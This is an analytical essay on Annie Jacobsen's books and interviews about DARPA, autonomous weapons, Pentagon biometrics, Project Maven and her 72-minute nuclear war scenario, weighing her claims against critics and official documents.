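# Annie Jacobsen on military AI, DARPA and automation in nuclear war

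## Jacobsen's career and reporting on DARPA, autonomous weapons and surveillance

Annie Jacobsen is an American investigative journalist who writes about weapons research, intelligence work and war. She draws on declassified papers and long interviews, mostly with retired officials. Much of her work follows the US military's transfer of tasks from people to machines. These tasks included listening and calculating in the 1960s and identifying suspects in Afghanistan, and may one day include choosing whom to kill. *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015) is her history of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In it, she warned about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

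Jacobsen was a member of Princeton's class of 1989 and was a contributing editor at the Los Angeles Times when *Area 51*, her book about the secret Nevada base where the CIA and the Air Force tested spy planes, came out in 2011. *Operation Paperclip* (2014) covers the German scientists whom the US government recruited after the Second World War. Her history of DARPA, *The Pentagon's Brain*, was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize in History; The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2016) lists T. J. Stiles as the winner. She then wrote *Phenomena*, on government research into psychics, and *Surprise, Kill, Vanish*, on the CIA's paramilitary officers. *First Platoon* (2021) covers the collection of biometric data in Afghanistan. *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), the most prominent of the books, follows an imagined nuclear war from first launch to nuclear winter.

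### Old men's memories

Jacobsen described her reporting methods to an audience at Google in 2015. A physicist who had worked on stealth technology told her to "look up, not down", meaning that if someone refuses an interview, she should ask that person's boss, and then the boss's boss. When nobody at the Pentagon would tell her even the basics of laser weapons, she went to Charles Townes, the inventor of the laser, who was still giving interviews at 98. She has found that people like him want to share what they can as they get older. *An Uncensored Look into the Pentagon's Brain* (Shuye, 2016) reports that she interviewed 71 people for the DARPA book. According to the publisher's description of *Area 51* on Apple Books, her sources for that book included nineteen men aged 75 to 92 who had served at the base and 55 others with links to it.

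Interviews can correct the written record. Jacobsen showed the Google audience a personnel file that places an Air Force officer, Frank Murray, at the Pentagon during a period when he was at Area 51. Robert Norris and Jeffrey Richelson, two historians of nuclear weapons and intelligence, are among her harshest critics, but their *Review of Annie Jacobsen's "Area 51"* acknowledges that the interviews describe life at the base in more detail than anyone had managed before.

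But sources' memories can be as wrong as personnel files. One of the *Area 51* sources recalled that satellites often passed over the base in late 1959, a mistake that checking a list of launches would have caught. Norris and Richelson point out that only two Soviet satellites were in orbit then, one of which never came within 12,000 miles of the Earth, and that Moscow did not begin experimenting with photographic satellites until 1962.

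The Roswell chapter is much worse. In July 1947 a rancher in New Mexico found metallic debris, which enthusiasts later took for the wreck of an alien spacecraft. Jacobsen rejects that explanation. In her account, Stalin hoped to cause panic by sending an aircraft to America with child-size pilots whom Americans would mistake for Martians. The Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele had surgically deformed them. The craft crashed, and in 1951 the remains went to Nevada for a small team of engineers to study. Her only source for this story is one unnamed retired engineer. The Air Force had reported in 1994 that the debris came from Project MOGUL, a secret program that used long trains of balloons to listen for Soviet nuclear tests. Norris and Richelson call it "authorial malpractice" that Jacobsen never mentions the 1,000-page Air Force report.

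According to The Space Review's *Roswell that ends well*, Bill Weir of ABC's *Nightline* spoke to the engineer and found him confused and his story inconsistent with the book. By the same account, Jacobsen told Weir that once she judges a source credible, she sees no need to question further what the source tells her. Publishers Weekly's review, *Area 51* (2011), described the rest of the book as thoroughly researched and sensible but concluded that Jacobsen had demolished her own credibility.

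Jacobsen has not withdrawn the claim. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked her about UFOs in Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (2025), she answered that what happened was "a terrible human experiment program". Her evidence was that her source had told her he was involved in it and maintained this until he died. She offered Cowen no document or second witness, and a source's consistency is poor evidence that his story is true. This does not discredit her interviews with other sources, since a named official describing his own former job is a different kind of witness from an anonymous one with an uncorroborated secret, but a reader has to check which kind of witness each claim relies on.

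### What DARPA built

The US government created the agency as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised it by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The name gained the D, for "Defense", in 1972. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its roughly 120 program managers share about $3 billion a year, hire universities and contractors, and can start or stop a project with very little paperwork. Jacobsen told Brosnahan in *DARPA*, a 2018 interview for the American television network PBS, that the agency does not deploy weapons and that the armed services and intelligence agencies decide what to use. She told the Google audience that one of the agency's first tasks was to calculate how long a Soviet nuclear missile would take to reach Washington. The answer was 1,600 seconds, a little under 27 minutes.

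That number helps explain the computing programs. In the early 1960s, a call between the White House and the Kremlin in a nuclear crisis had to go through an operator and a telephone dial. According to Jacobsen, Congress found this unacceptable, and the job of improving command and control went to J. C. R. Licklider, who joined ARPA in 1962. Licklider imagined an "intergalactic network" of computers, which became the ARPANET and then the internet. In the early 1980s, another program manager, Jack Thorpe, used networked computers to build SIMNET, a war game in which many players fight simulated land and air battles. The agency's first investments in AI also date to the early 1960s, according to Dr. Turek, a DARPA official, in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*.

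The other strand, sensors, leads most directly to weapons. During the Vietnam War, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked JASON, a group of academic scientists who spent their summers on defense problems, whether nuclear weapons could close the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the enemy's supply route through the jungle. JASON advised against it, because the Viet Cong would make a new trail around the damage, and proposed an electronic fence instead. Navy crews flew low over the trail and dropped dart-shaped listening devices about three feet long. The sensors radioed what they picked up to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed it to a computer center in Thailand. Staff there tried to work out where trucks and fighters were moving, and aircraft went out to bomb them. Without the staff in Thailand, this system would be, in outline, an autonomous weapon.

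The drones of that war were unarmed, and their operator sat in a jeep near enemy lines with racks of equipment. Over the next two decades, DARPA's engineers worked on arming them and moving the operator farther away. By the Gulf War of 1991, the circling aircraft had become JSTARS, a radar plane with 600,000 lines of code that passed information to commanders during the fighting. Later, in Iraq, homemade bombs costing $25 came to cause 63 percent of coalition deaths, by Jacobsen's figure, and spending on robots rose sharply. Jacobsen treats these robots fairly, reporting that the bomb-disposal technicians she interviewed were deeply grateful for a machine that approached the bomb in their place.

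The lineage is persuasive as a history of military technology but less so as a history of DARPA. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who had done her own reporting on JASON, reviewed the book for *Nature* in 2015. She wrote that the chapter on the fence has little to do with DARPA and that Jacobsen exaggerates JASON's place in the agency's programs. Jacobsen has also given different accounts of where sensor technology began. At Google she traced all of it to the fence, but in 2018 she told Brosnahan that it began with devices for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. The later account fits better with Finkbeiner's outline, in which VELA, a program to detect nuclear explosions, was among ARPA's first.

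### What DARPA hoped for

After the Soviet Union collapsed, DARPA learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program had been and began hiring biologists. In 1999 it set up a Defense Sciences Office under Michael Goldblatt, a biologist and venture capitalist who told his staff that soldiers without physical or cognitive limits would be key to winning future wars. The table compares what existed when Jacobsen wrote with what people hoped for. It draws on her Google talk and two excerpts from the book, *Engineering Humans for War* in Defense One (2015) and another in Time.

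| Program | People | What existed | What was still a hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeletons, later the TALOS suit | Gen. Paul Gorman, who sketched the idea; US Special Operations Command | Two programs by 2001; work on TALOS from 2013 | A "fully functional" armored suit by 2018 |
| Persistence in Combat | Goldblatt | A biotechnology firm at work on a pain vaccine | Seconds of agony, then 30 days without pain |
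| Continually Assisted Performance | Goldblatt's office | Experiments with the drug modafinil | Soldiers who need little or no sleep for a week |
| Brain-Machine Interface | Eric Eisenstadt | Rats that an operator can steer | Soldiers who communicate by thought |
| Revolutionizing Prosthetics | DEKA; Johns Hopkins University | A robotic arm | An arm that amputees prefer to a hook |
| Synthetic cognition | Garrett Kenyon, Los Alamos | A computer model of primate vision | An artificial brain |

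To her credit, Jacobsen reported the gap herself in one case. Veterans who had demonstrated the prosthetic arm on television told her that they went home and put their old hooks back on, a design from the 1920s. But Goldblatt, who had left DARPA in 2004, could discuss only unclassified work, and from his silence about the rest and the progress of the exoskeleton, she inferred that such programs might be closer to reality than anyone realized. The exoskeleton's later history has not supported that inference. The "Iron Man" suit that President Obama announced in 2014 is still not a reality, as Small Wars Journal (2026) noted. The suit that the Army field-tested in 2022 was designed to prevent back injuries, according to Laser Wars.

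The brain research matters most to Jacobsen's argument. About 300,000 Americans came home from Iraq and Afghanistan with traumatic brain injuries, and DARPA said it was putting chips into brain tissue to restore memory and thought. Jacobsen doubts that this was the only aim, since DARPA's job is to develop weapons and another department is responsible for healing veterans. In NPR's *Pulling Back The Curtain On DARPA, The Pentagon's 'Brain'* (2015), she said the Pentagon had pursued artificial intelligence for decades and kept meeting a barrier. She said only that her sources "suggested" that the key lay inside the human brain and that the implants were prototypes for getting at it. Scientific American also reported concern that brain stimulation meant to heal soldiers could be used to enhance them for combat. The more specific idea that implants were a route to AI rests on what unnamed scientists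 supposed about programs that Jacobsen could not see.

### From research to killer robots

Jacobsen fears what she calls hunter-killer drones. Her "poor man's example" on NPR was a drone that is shown a photograph of a man and told to go and kill him. She found the ambition to build them in unclassified Pentagon plans, running to 2038, for unmanned systems. But combat commanders and drone operators told her that they did not trust such machines, which have no morality and make too many mistakes. Kenyon, whose laboratory was trying to build the artificial brain, told her that "robot assassins are a very bad idea" and that the technical hurdles were enormous anyway, because computers could not yet really see.

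She gives two reasons why the resistance might not hold. The first is competition. DARPA exists to prevent technological surprise, so if an intelligent machine is possible, the agency will want America to have it before China or Russia does. She quotes the physicist Steve Omohundro, who believed that an arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun. The second is money. The Defense Science Board, whose members she describes as current or retired defense contractors, had replaced the professors of JASON as DARPA's advisers. Her case would have been stronger without the brain chips, since neither reason depends on them.

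During Jacobsen's talk at Google, an audience member asked how citizens could keep buggy software from firing weapons by itself. Jacobsen described a Pentagon course in robot ethics that had failed to overcome officers' distrust of robots. She also described Narrative Networks, a DARPA program that was studying oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust. In her "estimation", the program was DARPA's response to the officers' distrust, a connection she drew herself after reading about the two separately. Finkbeiner mentions a similar passage in Jacobsen's book, which wonders whether soldiers might be injected with the hormone so that they trust robots. Finkbeiner calls the technique "argument-by-juxtaposition" and says it is effective in fiction but unconvincing elsewhere.

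The man who asked the question had a better example from the 1990s, when he trained crews of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. He taught them that the computer's assessment of the battle was better than theirs, so they should shoot when it called for a shot. Such weapons predate the debate about them. The Center for Public Integrity has reported that a handful of largely autonomous systems have been in service for decades in limited defensive roles, such as shooting down missiles heading for a ship.

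Other reviewers were kinder than Finkbeiner. Kirkus Reviews' *The Pentagon's Brain* praised the book as a thoroughly crafted narrative with the intrigue of a spy novel, and History News Network's *Review of Annie Jacobsen's "The Pentagon's Brain"* called it the most comprehensive history of DARPA to date. In 2017, Sharon Weinberger, a national security editor, published *The Imagineers of War*. Publishers Weekly's *The Imagineers of War* (2017) described her book as a deep history of the organization, whereas Jacobsen had written a chronicle of technologies. This was roughly what Finkbeiner had wanted from Jacobsen's book, which she felt did not explain how the agency stays ahead of the next war or whether its freedom has drawbacks. Finkbeiner nonetheless thought that Jacobsen had asked an important question about the risk of letting lethal technologies develop in secret.

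### *First Platoon*: data and the decision to kill

*First Platoon* is about how the military decides who the enemy is before a strike. In Iraq, FBI agents had taught Defense Department staff to lift fingerprints from bomb parts. The Pentagon needed records to match those prints to names, so in Afghanistan it sent young soldiers from village to village with handheld devices to record fingerprints, irises and faces for the Automated Biometric Identification System, or ABIS. The goal was to cover 80 percent of the population, about 25 million people, Jacobsen said in NPR's *'First Platoon' Examines How War On Terror Birthed Pentagon's Biometrics ID System* (2021). Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether it reached that goal. One result came in June 2012, when the platoon of the title arrested a senior Taliban operative whose scan was already on file, according to a review in HistoryNet.

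A month later the platoon got a new leader, First Lieutenant Clint Lorance. On his fourth day he ordered his men to fire on three Afghans who had been riding a motorcycle, and two died. An Army court convicted Lorance of second-degree murder and sentenced him to 19 years. His lawyers later argued that biometric data tied the dead men to bomb-making, and President Trump pardoned him in November 2019. Jacobsen went through the data and found that one of the lawyers had matched the victims, who were grape farmers, to known bomb makers with similar but different names. Biometric Update's *Misuse of biometric system won accused U.S. war criminal a presidential pardon* pointed out that it is unclear whether the defense team's data even came from ABIS. Lorance had allegedly told his soldiers not to take the dead men's biometrics.

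This is Jacobsen's reporting at its best, because the claim is specific and others can check it against names and records. In the Lorance case, people made a bad match using a scanner that worked, and the word "biometric" made the match seem more reliable than it was. Her wider conclusions need more support than the case provides. For instance, she told NPR that China's mass collection of biometrics from Uighurs in essence took a page from the Pentagon's playbook, but in that interview she pointed to a resemblance and gave no evidence of copying.

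### The warning eleven years on

The data war in Afghanistan led fairly directly to the Pentagon's best-known AI project. In 2011 a Marine intelligence officer, Drew Cukor, helped bring in software from Palantir, which combined fingerprints, weather and other records to track the makers of roadside bombs. In 2017 Cukor became the first head of Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video. Kraus (2026) tells this story in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The first demonstration model cost $120,000, and a San Francisco startup trained it on unclassified drone footage. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help, more than half of its detections were wrong.

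Maven improved, and in 2022 an Army corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. In the first half of 2026 the software reportedly supported the US war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. A person still approves each target, though one officer described the work as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, told Manson that all of it would eventually be automated. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

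Jacobsen was right about the direction in 2015, and officers now cite the competitive pressure she described as their reason. She was much less accurate about how it would happen. Computers learned to see by training on large numbers of images, without help from brain implants, and in Kraus's account the push came from a Marine colonel and commercial firms rather than from a secret DARPA laboratory. The officers' distrust faded without the use of oxytocin. One sharp skeptic took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of Maven's work and was persuaded of its value within a few years. The secrecy that worried her is real, since Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

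Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves its targets. Other projects come closer. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that the United States was about a decade from being able to build a robot that could decide by itself whom to kill, though it had no intention of doing so, according to a New York Times report reprinted as Transcend's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*. That decade has now passed, and Manson's book describes work on an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. It also covers a project to let more than 30 boats communicate autonomously and another that produced armed autonomous jet skis.

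In the excerpt in Time, Jacobsen describes a four-day UN meeting in Geneva in 2013 where delegates debated whether to outlaw autonomous weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey testified to the UN that no weapon should select human targets by itself and attack them with lethal force. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's chapter on the subject, more than a decade of such efforts has produced no serious policy results, and governments have not even agreed on what "autonomy" means.

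## Jacobsen's account of how a nuclear war would unfold

*Nuclear War: A Scenario* opens with a missile launch in North Korea and ends 72 minutes later, after the United States and Russia have fired nearly all the nuclear weapons they had ready. Jacobsen leaves out the politics that might lead to such a war. The physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first thermonuclear bomb, told her he had always most feared a mad leader who launches for reasons nobody will ever know. She told Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’*, that she based the opening on this fear. North Korea suited this opening because, unlike the other nuclear powers, it does not announce its missile tests, so American officers must judge from the launch itself whether it is an attack.

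In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Jacobsen said of this scenario, "It is one of many," and she does not present it as the most likely. She argues that after the first launch, officials would have so little time, and their procedures would push them so hard toward firing back, that almost nothing could keep the war small. Krajewski (2026) reports in *Po perfekcyjnej trylogii science fiction i nowym Bondzie, ten reżyser nakręci film* that Denis Villeneuve, the director of the *Dune* films, still plans to film the book after he makes a James Bond film. Krajewski expects shooting to start in 2029 at the earliest.

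### From launch to minute 72

In Jacobsen's scenario, a US satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust less than a second after launch. The satellite is part of the early-warning system, the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and estimate where the missiles are going. The missile, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), is heading for the Pentagon with a one-megaton nuclear warhead. ICBMs travel between continents in about half an hour, and nobody can call them back after launch.

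The satellite data goes to several military facilities at once, including bunkers under the Pentagon, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, whose commander would pass a launch order to the forces. The satellites and bunkers are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a government uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a launch. The president hears about the missile 3 minutes and 15 seconds after launch, according to Collina's (2024) timeline of the book's events in *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine.

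At around nine minutes, ground radars pick up the missile as it comes over the horizon, which gives commanders a second confirmation. At about the same time, they try to shoot it down with interceptors, missiles meant to destroy a warhead in flight. The United States has 44 interceptors, and they have succeeded in about half of tests, Jacobsen said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*. In the scenario, the United States fires four, and all miss.

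A second North Korean weapon hits the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in central California before the first missile reaches its target. After that explosion, at 23 minutes, the president orders an attack on North Korea with 82 warheads. At 33 minutes the first missile destroys the Pentagon. Jacobsen takes her description of the effects from Defense Department documents based on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Cold War atmospheric tests. Nothing survives near the center, the blast knocks down buildings within about three miles, and car upholstery catches fire seven and a half miles away.

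The war with Russia starts by mistake. Jacobsen says that America's land-based missiles do not have the range to reach North Korea without flying over Russia. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, told her this, and the former defense secretary Leon Panetta confirmed it. Russia's warning satellites can also register sunlight or clouds as a launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, acknowledged to her that the satellites have serious flaws. Forty-one minutes into the scenario, the Russians detect what they take for a massive American attack and launch 1,000 warheads in response.

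A phone call might prevent this if someone answered and believed the caller. Jacobsen argues that nobody would, citing a case from November 2022, when news media wrongly reported that a Russian missile had hit Poland, a NATO member. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that he had been unable to reach his Russian counterpart. Jacobsen puts the delay at about 36 hours. The example is a good one because the United States and Russia were not even fighting each other at the time. Jacobsen also told 80,000 Hours that Kennedy asked Licklider for a faster way to communicate, whereas in her earlier account the pressure came from Congress.

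Before American warheads destroy North Korea, it sets off another weapon high above the United States. The explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that shuts down the power grid and the systems that control dams, railways and refineries. By the time the Russian missiles are on their way, the president is dead or missing, and the defense secretary has taken the oath as his successor. The new president asks why the country should kill millions more people when its own are already doomed. The STRATCOM commander insists on striking back, and the United States fires everything it has left at Russia. Jacobsen told Mechanic that many of the defense secretary's decisions came from her conversations with William Perry, who once held the job.

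### Where the minutes come from

No agency would officially give Jacobsen the 1,600-second flight time of a Soviet missile. She found it in a San Diego library, among the papers of Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist. The JASON scientists had worked it out for him in three phases:

- Boost, when the rocket engine burns: 5 minutes, or 300 seconds.
- Midcourse, when the warhead coasts through space: 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds.
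- Descent through the atmosphere to the target: 100 seconds.

That adds up to 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Theodore Postol, an emeritus professor at MIT, calculated for Jacobsen that a missile from North Korea would take 33 minutes. One launched from a submarine close to the coast would take less than 10. Jacobsen found a Pentagon budget document with maps showing foreign submarines that had come within a couple of hundred miles of the East Coast.

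The table shows how much time would be left after subtracting the scenario's two delays from these flight times. For simplicity, it uses the same delays in every case, 3 minutes and 15 seconds for officials to reach the president and nine minutes for them to get radar confirmation.

| Launched from | Flight time | Left when the president hears | Left after radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 26 min 40 s | 23 min 25 s | 17 min 40 s |
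| North Korea | 33 min | 29 min 45 s | 24 min |
| A submarine near the coast | Under 10 min | Under 6 min 45 s | Under 1 min |

Satellites can track a missile only while its engine burns. By Jacobsen's figures, they lose it five minutes after launch, and radar does not detect it until about nine. If a president has six minutes to decide, starting 3 minutes and 15 seconds after launch, neither system can track the missile for about four of those minutes. Nor can anyone tell what it is carrying. In the book, the president asks how his advisers know that the warhead is nuclear, and the answer is that they do not. The same question came up in Jacobsen's interviews.

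### Launching before the bombs land

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons in response to a detected attack before the incoming warheads explode. The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from the 400 ICBMs that the United States keeps in silos at publicly known locations, because a large enough attack could destroy many of them on the ground. They can launch about a minute after the president's order, so a president with half an hour's warning can use them before they are lost. Submarines and bombers add less pressure, because an enemy cannot find the submarines, which need about 15 minutes to fire, and the bombers can turn back.

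In *Nuclear war happens in seconds and minutes, not days and weeks*, Jacobsen writes that under this policy the president "will launch" once radar has confirmed the attack. She quotes Perry, who told her that after a warning "we prepare to launch" and "We do not wait." A president can still decide against launching after preparing to, so Perry's words are better evidence that the president would prepare to launch than that he would launch. Jacobsen is aware of the objection. She told 80,000 Hours that "pundits with PhDs" dispute the details, but that it matters more for the public to know that launch on warning exists at all.

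Jacobsen's scenario does not quite depict launch on warning. Collina, a former policy adviser at the Ploughshares Fund, which supports work to reduce nuclear dangers, points out that the president gives his order only after the explosion in California has proved the attack real. Collina still thinks the scenario is close to launch on warning, because advisers are rushing the president while a second warhead heads for Washington. That warhead is ten minutes from landing when the order goes out. But a single missile aimed at the Pentagon does not threaten 400 silos in other parts of the country, so the fear of losing them cannot fully explain the rush.

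Another reason Jacobsen gives is the "damage limitation requirement", under which the president must try to limit further harm to the United States. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to President Obama, explained it to her. Advisers would assume that an enemy who has fired one missile is about to fire more, since nobody would be insane enough to send only one, and they would want to destroy the rest of his arsenal before he could use it. This is also why the reply is so large. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said publicly that the United States would answer one North Korean missile with one of its own. Jacobsen instead relies on national security advisers and on a study by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, who put the number at about 80.

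### One person and six minutes

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority. Jacobsen's explanation is that a launch may have to happen within minutes, which leaves no time to convene Congress or the cabinet. Neither the defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a veto. When members of Congress questioned the president's authority during Trump's 2017 exchange of threats with North Korea, a report written for them confirmed it. But sole authority also lets a president start a nuclear war when no missile is coming, and speed is a poor justification for that because there is plenty of time to consult others. Collina would require the president to share this decision with Congress.

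A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football", which contains the Black Book, a list of strike options that one former aide compared to a Denny's menu. Postol, who is familiar with the contents, worries that the book simplifies the options so much that a president would hardly know what he was authorizing. A weather officer at STRATCOM would estimate how many people each option would kill. To give the order, the president reads codes from a card in his pocket, and an officer stationed beneath the Pentagon checks them.

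In Jacobsen's account, the STRATCOM commander wants a launch order, and the Secret Service wants to move the president. The defense secretary has to advise the president while planning his own escape so that some part of the government survives. Officials use the phrase "jamming the president" for military advisers pressing him for a large and immediate counterattack. Jacobsen expects the commander to obey the president's order. Glen McDuff, a weapons engineer and historian at Los Alamos, told her that she was more likely to win the Powerball lottery than to see a STRATCOM commander refuse. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, she allowed an exception for a commander who thought the president's behavior unreliable.

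Panetta and Perry both told her that presidents arrive at this moment badly prepared, because they have more urgent things to think about and almost do not want to know. Both men worked closely with presidents, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim. But Jacobsen readily acknowledges that no former president has spoken publicly about it, and she would welcome one who proved her sources wrong.

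The six-minute window is Jacobsen's name for the time a president has to choose a response. Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours host, asked why it is only six minutes when the missile takes about thirty. Jacobsen replied that other numbers exist and that she used this one because Ronald Reagan gave it in his memoir, where he called it irrational. She did not say how anyone arrived at it. A submarine attack would leave a president a little over six minutes at most. The number fits an ICBM attack less well, since the president in her scenario hears of the missile at 3 minutes and 15 seconds and gives his order at 23 minutes, almost 20 minutes later. Six minutes is best read as the worst case, although Jacobsen often speaks as if it applied to every attack.

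### "Madness"

Jacobsen's favorite word for American nuclear doctrine is "madness", according to the introduction to her interview with Conversations with Tyler. The word is partly a pun on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack because both would die. MAD is the extreme form of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. She grants that deterrence has worked so far, but objects that everything behind it assumes it will keep working. She found a talk to insiders in which STRATCOM's deputy commander, Thomas Bussiere, said that if deterrence fails, it all unravels. She came to believe he was right because of Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game that ended in catastrophe however it began.

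It could also fail because of a false alarm. One night in 1979, Perry, then a senior Pentagon research official, took a call reporting that more than 1,000 Soviet ICBMs were on their way, along with missiles from submarines. He was preparing to tell the president when he learned in a second call that someone had loaded a training tape into the warning system by mistake. Jacobsen counts about half a dozen documented false alarms, each with what she calls a "last-minute save". The checks worked in these cases, but each took minutes that a submarine attack might not allow.

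Tyler Cowen replied that life contains many kinds of madness and that the task is to find the least harmful one. Jacobsen partly concedes the difficulty. She told 80,000 Hours that people who decide nuclear war must never happen often come to think that deterrence may be the way to prevent it, and "get stuck in that loop". She has urged leaders to talk to one another and reduce the threat, but has otherwise stayed out of the argument over remedies.

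### Seventy-two minutes and five billion dead

Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. A few minutes later she said that hundreds of millions would die in the first 72 minutes and billions would starve afterward in the nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight. She repeats both numbers in interviews, and they are easy to confuse. The 72 minutes is how long the weapons would keep falling, while the five billion is an estimate from climate models of a famine that would last for years. Her evidence does not support the claim that five billion people would die in 72 minutes. She also said in the same interview that nuclear war "ends with everyone dead", which goes further than her own figure, since about eight billion people are alive today.

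AI has almost no place in this account. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that she was fascinated by people who think new technology has made ICBMs more dangerous. She said that their flight times follow from basic physics and will not change, and that even the new hypersonic missiles are slower than a ballistic missile. Nothing in that interview concerns AI. On April 5, 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its work on the risks of AI, released a podcast episode with her. The episode's page, Future of Life Institute's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War* (2024), lists eleven chapters, including ones on decisions under time pressure, submarines, interceptor missiles, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. None is about AI, although it may have come up in passing.

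## What nuclear specialists accept and dispute in that account

Specialists who reviewed *Nuclear War: A Scenario* mostly accept Jacobsen's description of the weapons, bunkers and procedures. They object more to how she has people use them. Ard (2024), a retired CIA officer who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, finds the opening attack plausible because North Korea has the missiles and "just might be crazy enough to try it". Ard also finds the miscommunication that follows believable. Ragland, in a review for Air University Press, notes that Jacobsen took the effects of the explosions from the standard reference, Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. Stewart's *A Timely Warning of the World's Demise*, written for a British Army research centre, calls the book "impressively researched".

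Ragland mainly objects that the story leaves almost no room for anyone to stop. Jacobsen mostly omits the back channels, ways of signalling restraint, lawyers and allies that governments have. Ard adds that a surprise attack on this scale would be an extremely serious intelligence failure, and that North Korea's leaders still seem to prefer survival to national suicide.

The harshest critic is Peter Huessy, an analyst who defends American deterrence policy. In *Nuclear War Book Jacobson's Nuclear Confusion*, he accuses Jacobsen of rigging the scenario and asks why North Korea would fire only two warheads at a country that could destroy it. Jacobsen's answer is that a mad leader, of the kind Garwin feared, might do so. That is hard to refute only because evidence about how a sane North Korean government behaves can't count against it.

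### Launch on warning: an option or a commitment?

According to Huessy, the United States has no launch-on-warning policy, so a president does not need to decide within six minutes. Jacobsen has argued the opposite, with varying strength. In *What to Expect if Nuclear War Breaks Out*, her summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, she writes that after a nuclear strike "U.S. policy dictates a nuclear counterattack". When 80,000 Hours asked her about launch on warning, she first said that the United States has such a policy "in general", then said only that "there's no policy that says you don't do that".

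Official documents support the weaker version. The United States can launch during an attack but does not need to do so for its threat of retaliation to be believable, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). The Biden administration sent the report to Congress in its last months. In his guidance, the president also directed the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch that way. ICBMs nevertheless stay on alert every day. War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, quotes policy guidance under which the United States would "retain the option of launching those forces promptly", partly to deter a surprise attack.

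Huessy is right that nothing in these documents obliges a president to fire on warning, but he is less convincing when he treats the option as unimportant. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) describes American forces as "operationally inclined" to fire either first or on warning, although official doctrine is to retaliate only after an attack. The paper's explanation is that US war plans aim mainly at enemy nuclear forces, and a missile silo is worth hitting only while the missile is still inside it. Blair, the former missile officer whose work Jacobsen used, wanted to abolish this posture, so he was not a neutral source. But supporters of the option also take it seriously. Nuño and Standley, two writers discussed in War on the Rocks, want nuclear crews to train harder for surprise launch orders.

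Records of exercises, which the government keeps secret, would largely settle this. If presidents and their stand-ins practice waiting out an attack as often as they practice launching before it lands, Huessy's reading is better.

### Would a president fire back, and with how much?

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Jacobsen how likely a full-scale American launch would be in response if Russia or China launched everything at the United States by mistake. She said it was certain, because she had interviewed people who "literally had the power to make sure that happened". Cowen suspected that few officials would tell an outside investigator that they might not do their job. He put the probability at 60 to 70 percent.

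Cowen's number is a guess, but his objection is good. Jacobsen's sources can tell her whether officers would carry out an order, but the president decides whether to give it. By her own account, presidents have hardly thought about that decision, which should make anyone less sure of what they would do. She replied that a president's restraint would only show how mad it is to own such arsenals. That may be true, but it doesn't change the odds of restraint. The exchange was also about a massive attack, and even if we were certain how a president would respond to that, we still wouldn't know how they would respond to one or two warheads from North Korea.

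Reviewers disagree on what the reply to North Korea consists of. Huessy says 82 ICBMs. Collina and Bennett (2025, in *Nuclear War*) count 82 warheads, while Ard mentions 50 Minuteman III missiles. These figures fit together if 82 is the number of warheads. Each Minuteman now carries one, so the other 32 must come from different weapons, presumably submarine missiles, which carry several. If so, Huessy is also wrong to complain that Jacobsen's president fires back only with land-based missiles. Jacobsen added to the confusion when she spoke to 80,000 Hours, referring first to 80-odd nuclear "weapons" and later to 80-odd nuclear "missiles".

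The 2024 guidance gives some support to both sides on whether a president would choose so large a strike. Planners must be able to tailor each response to the circumstances and must try to end any war with as little damage as possible. Every plan for responding to a limited attack must include a way to manage escalation. But the guidance also requires forces that can destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used, and doing that to a country with dozens of warheads, some on mobile launchers, could take many weapons.

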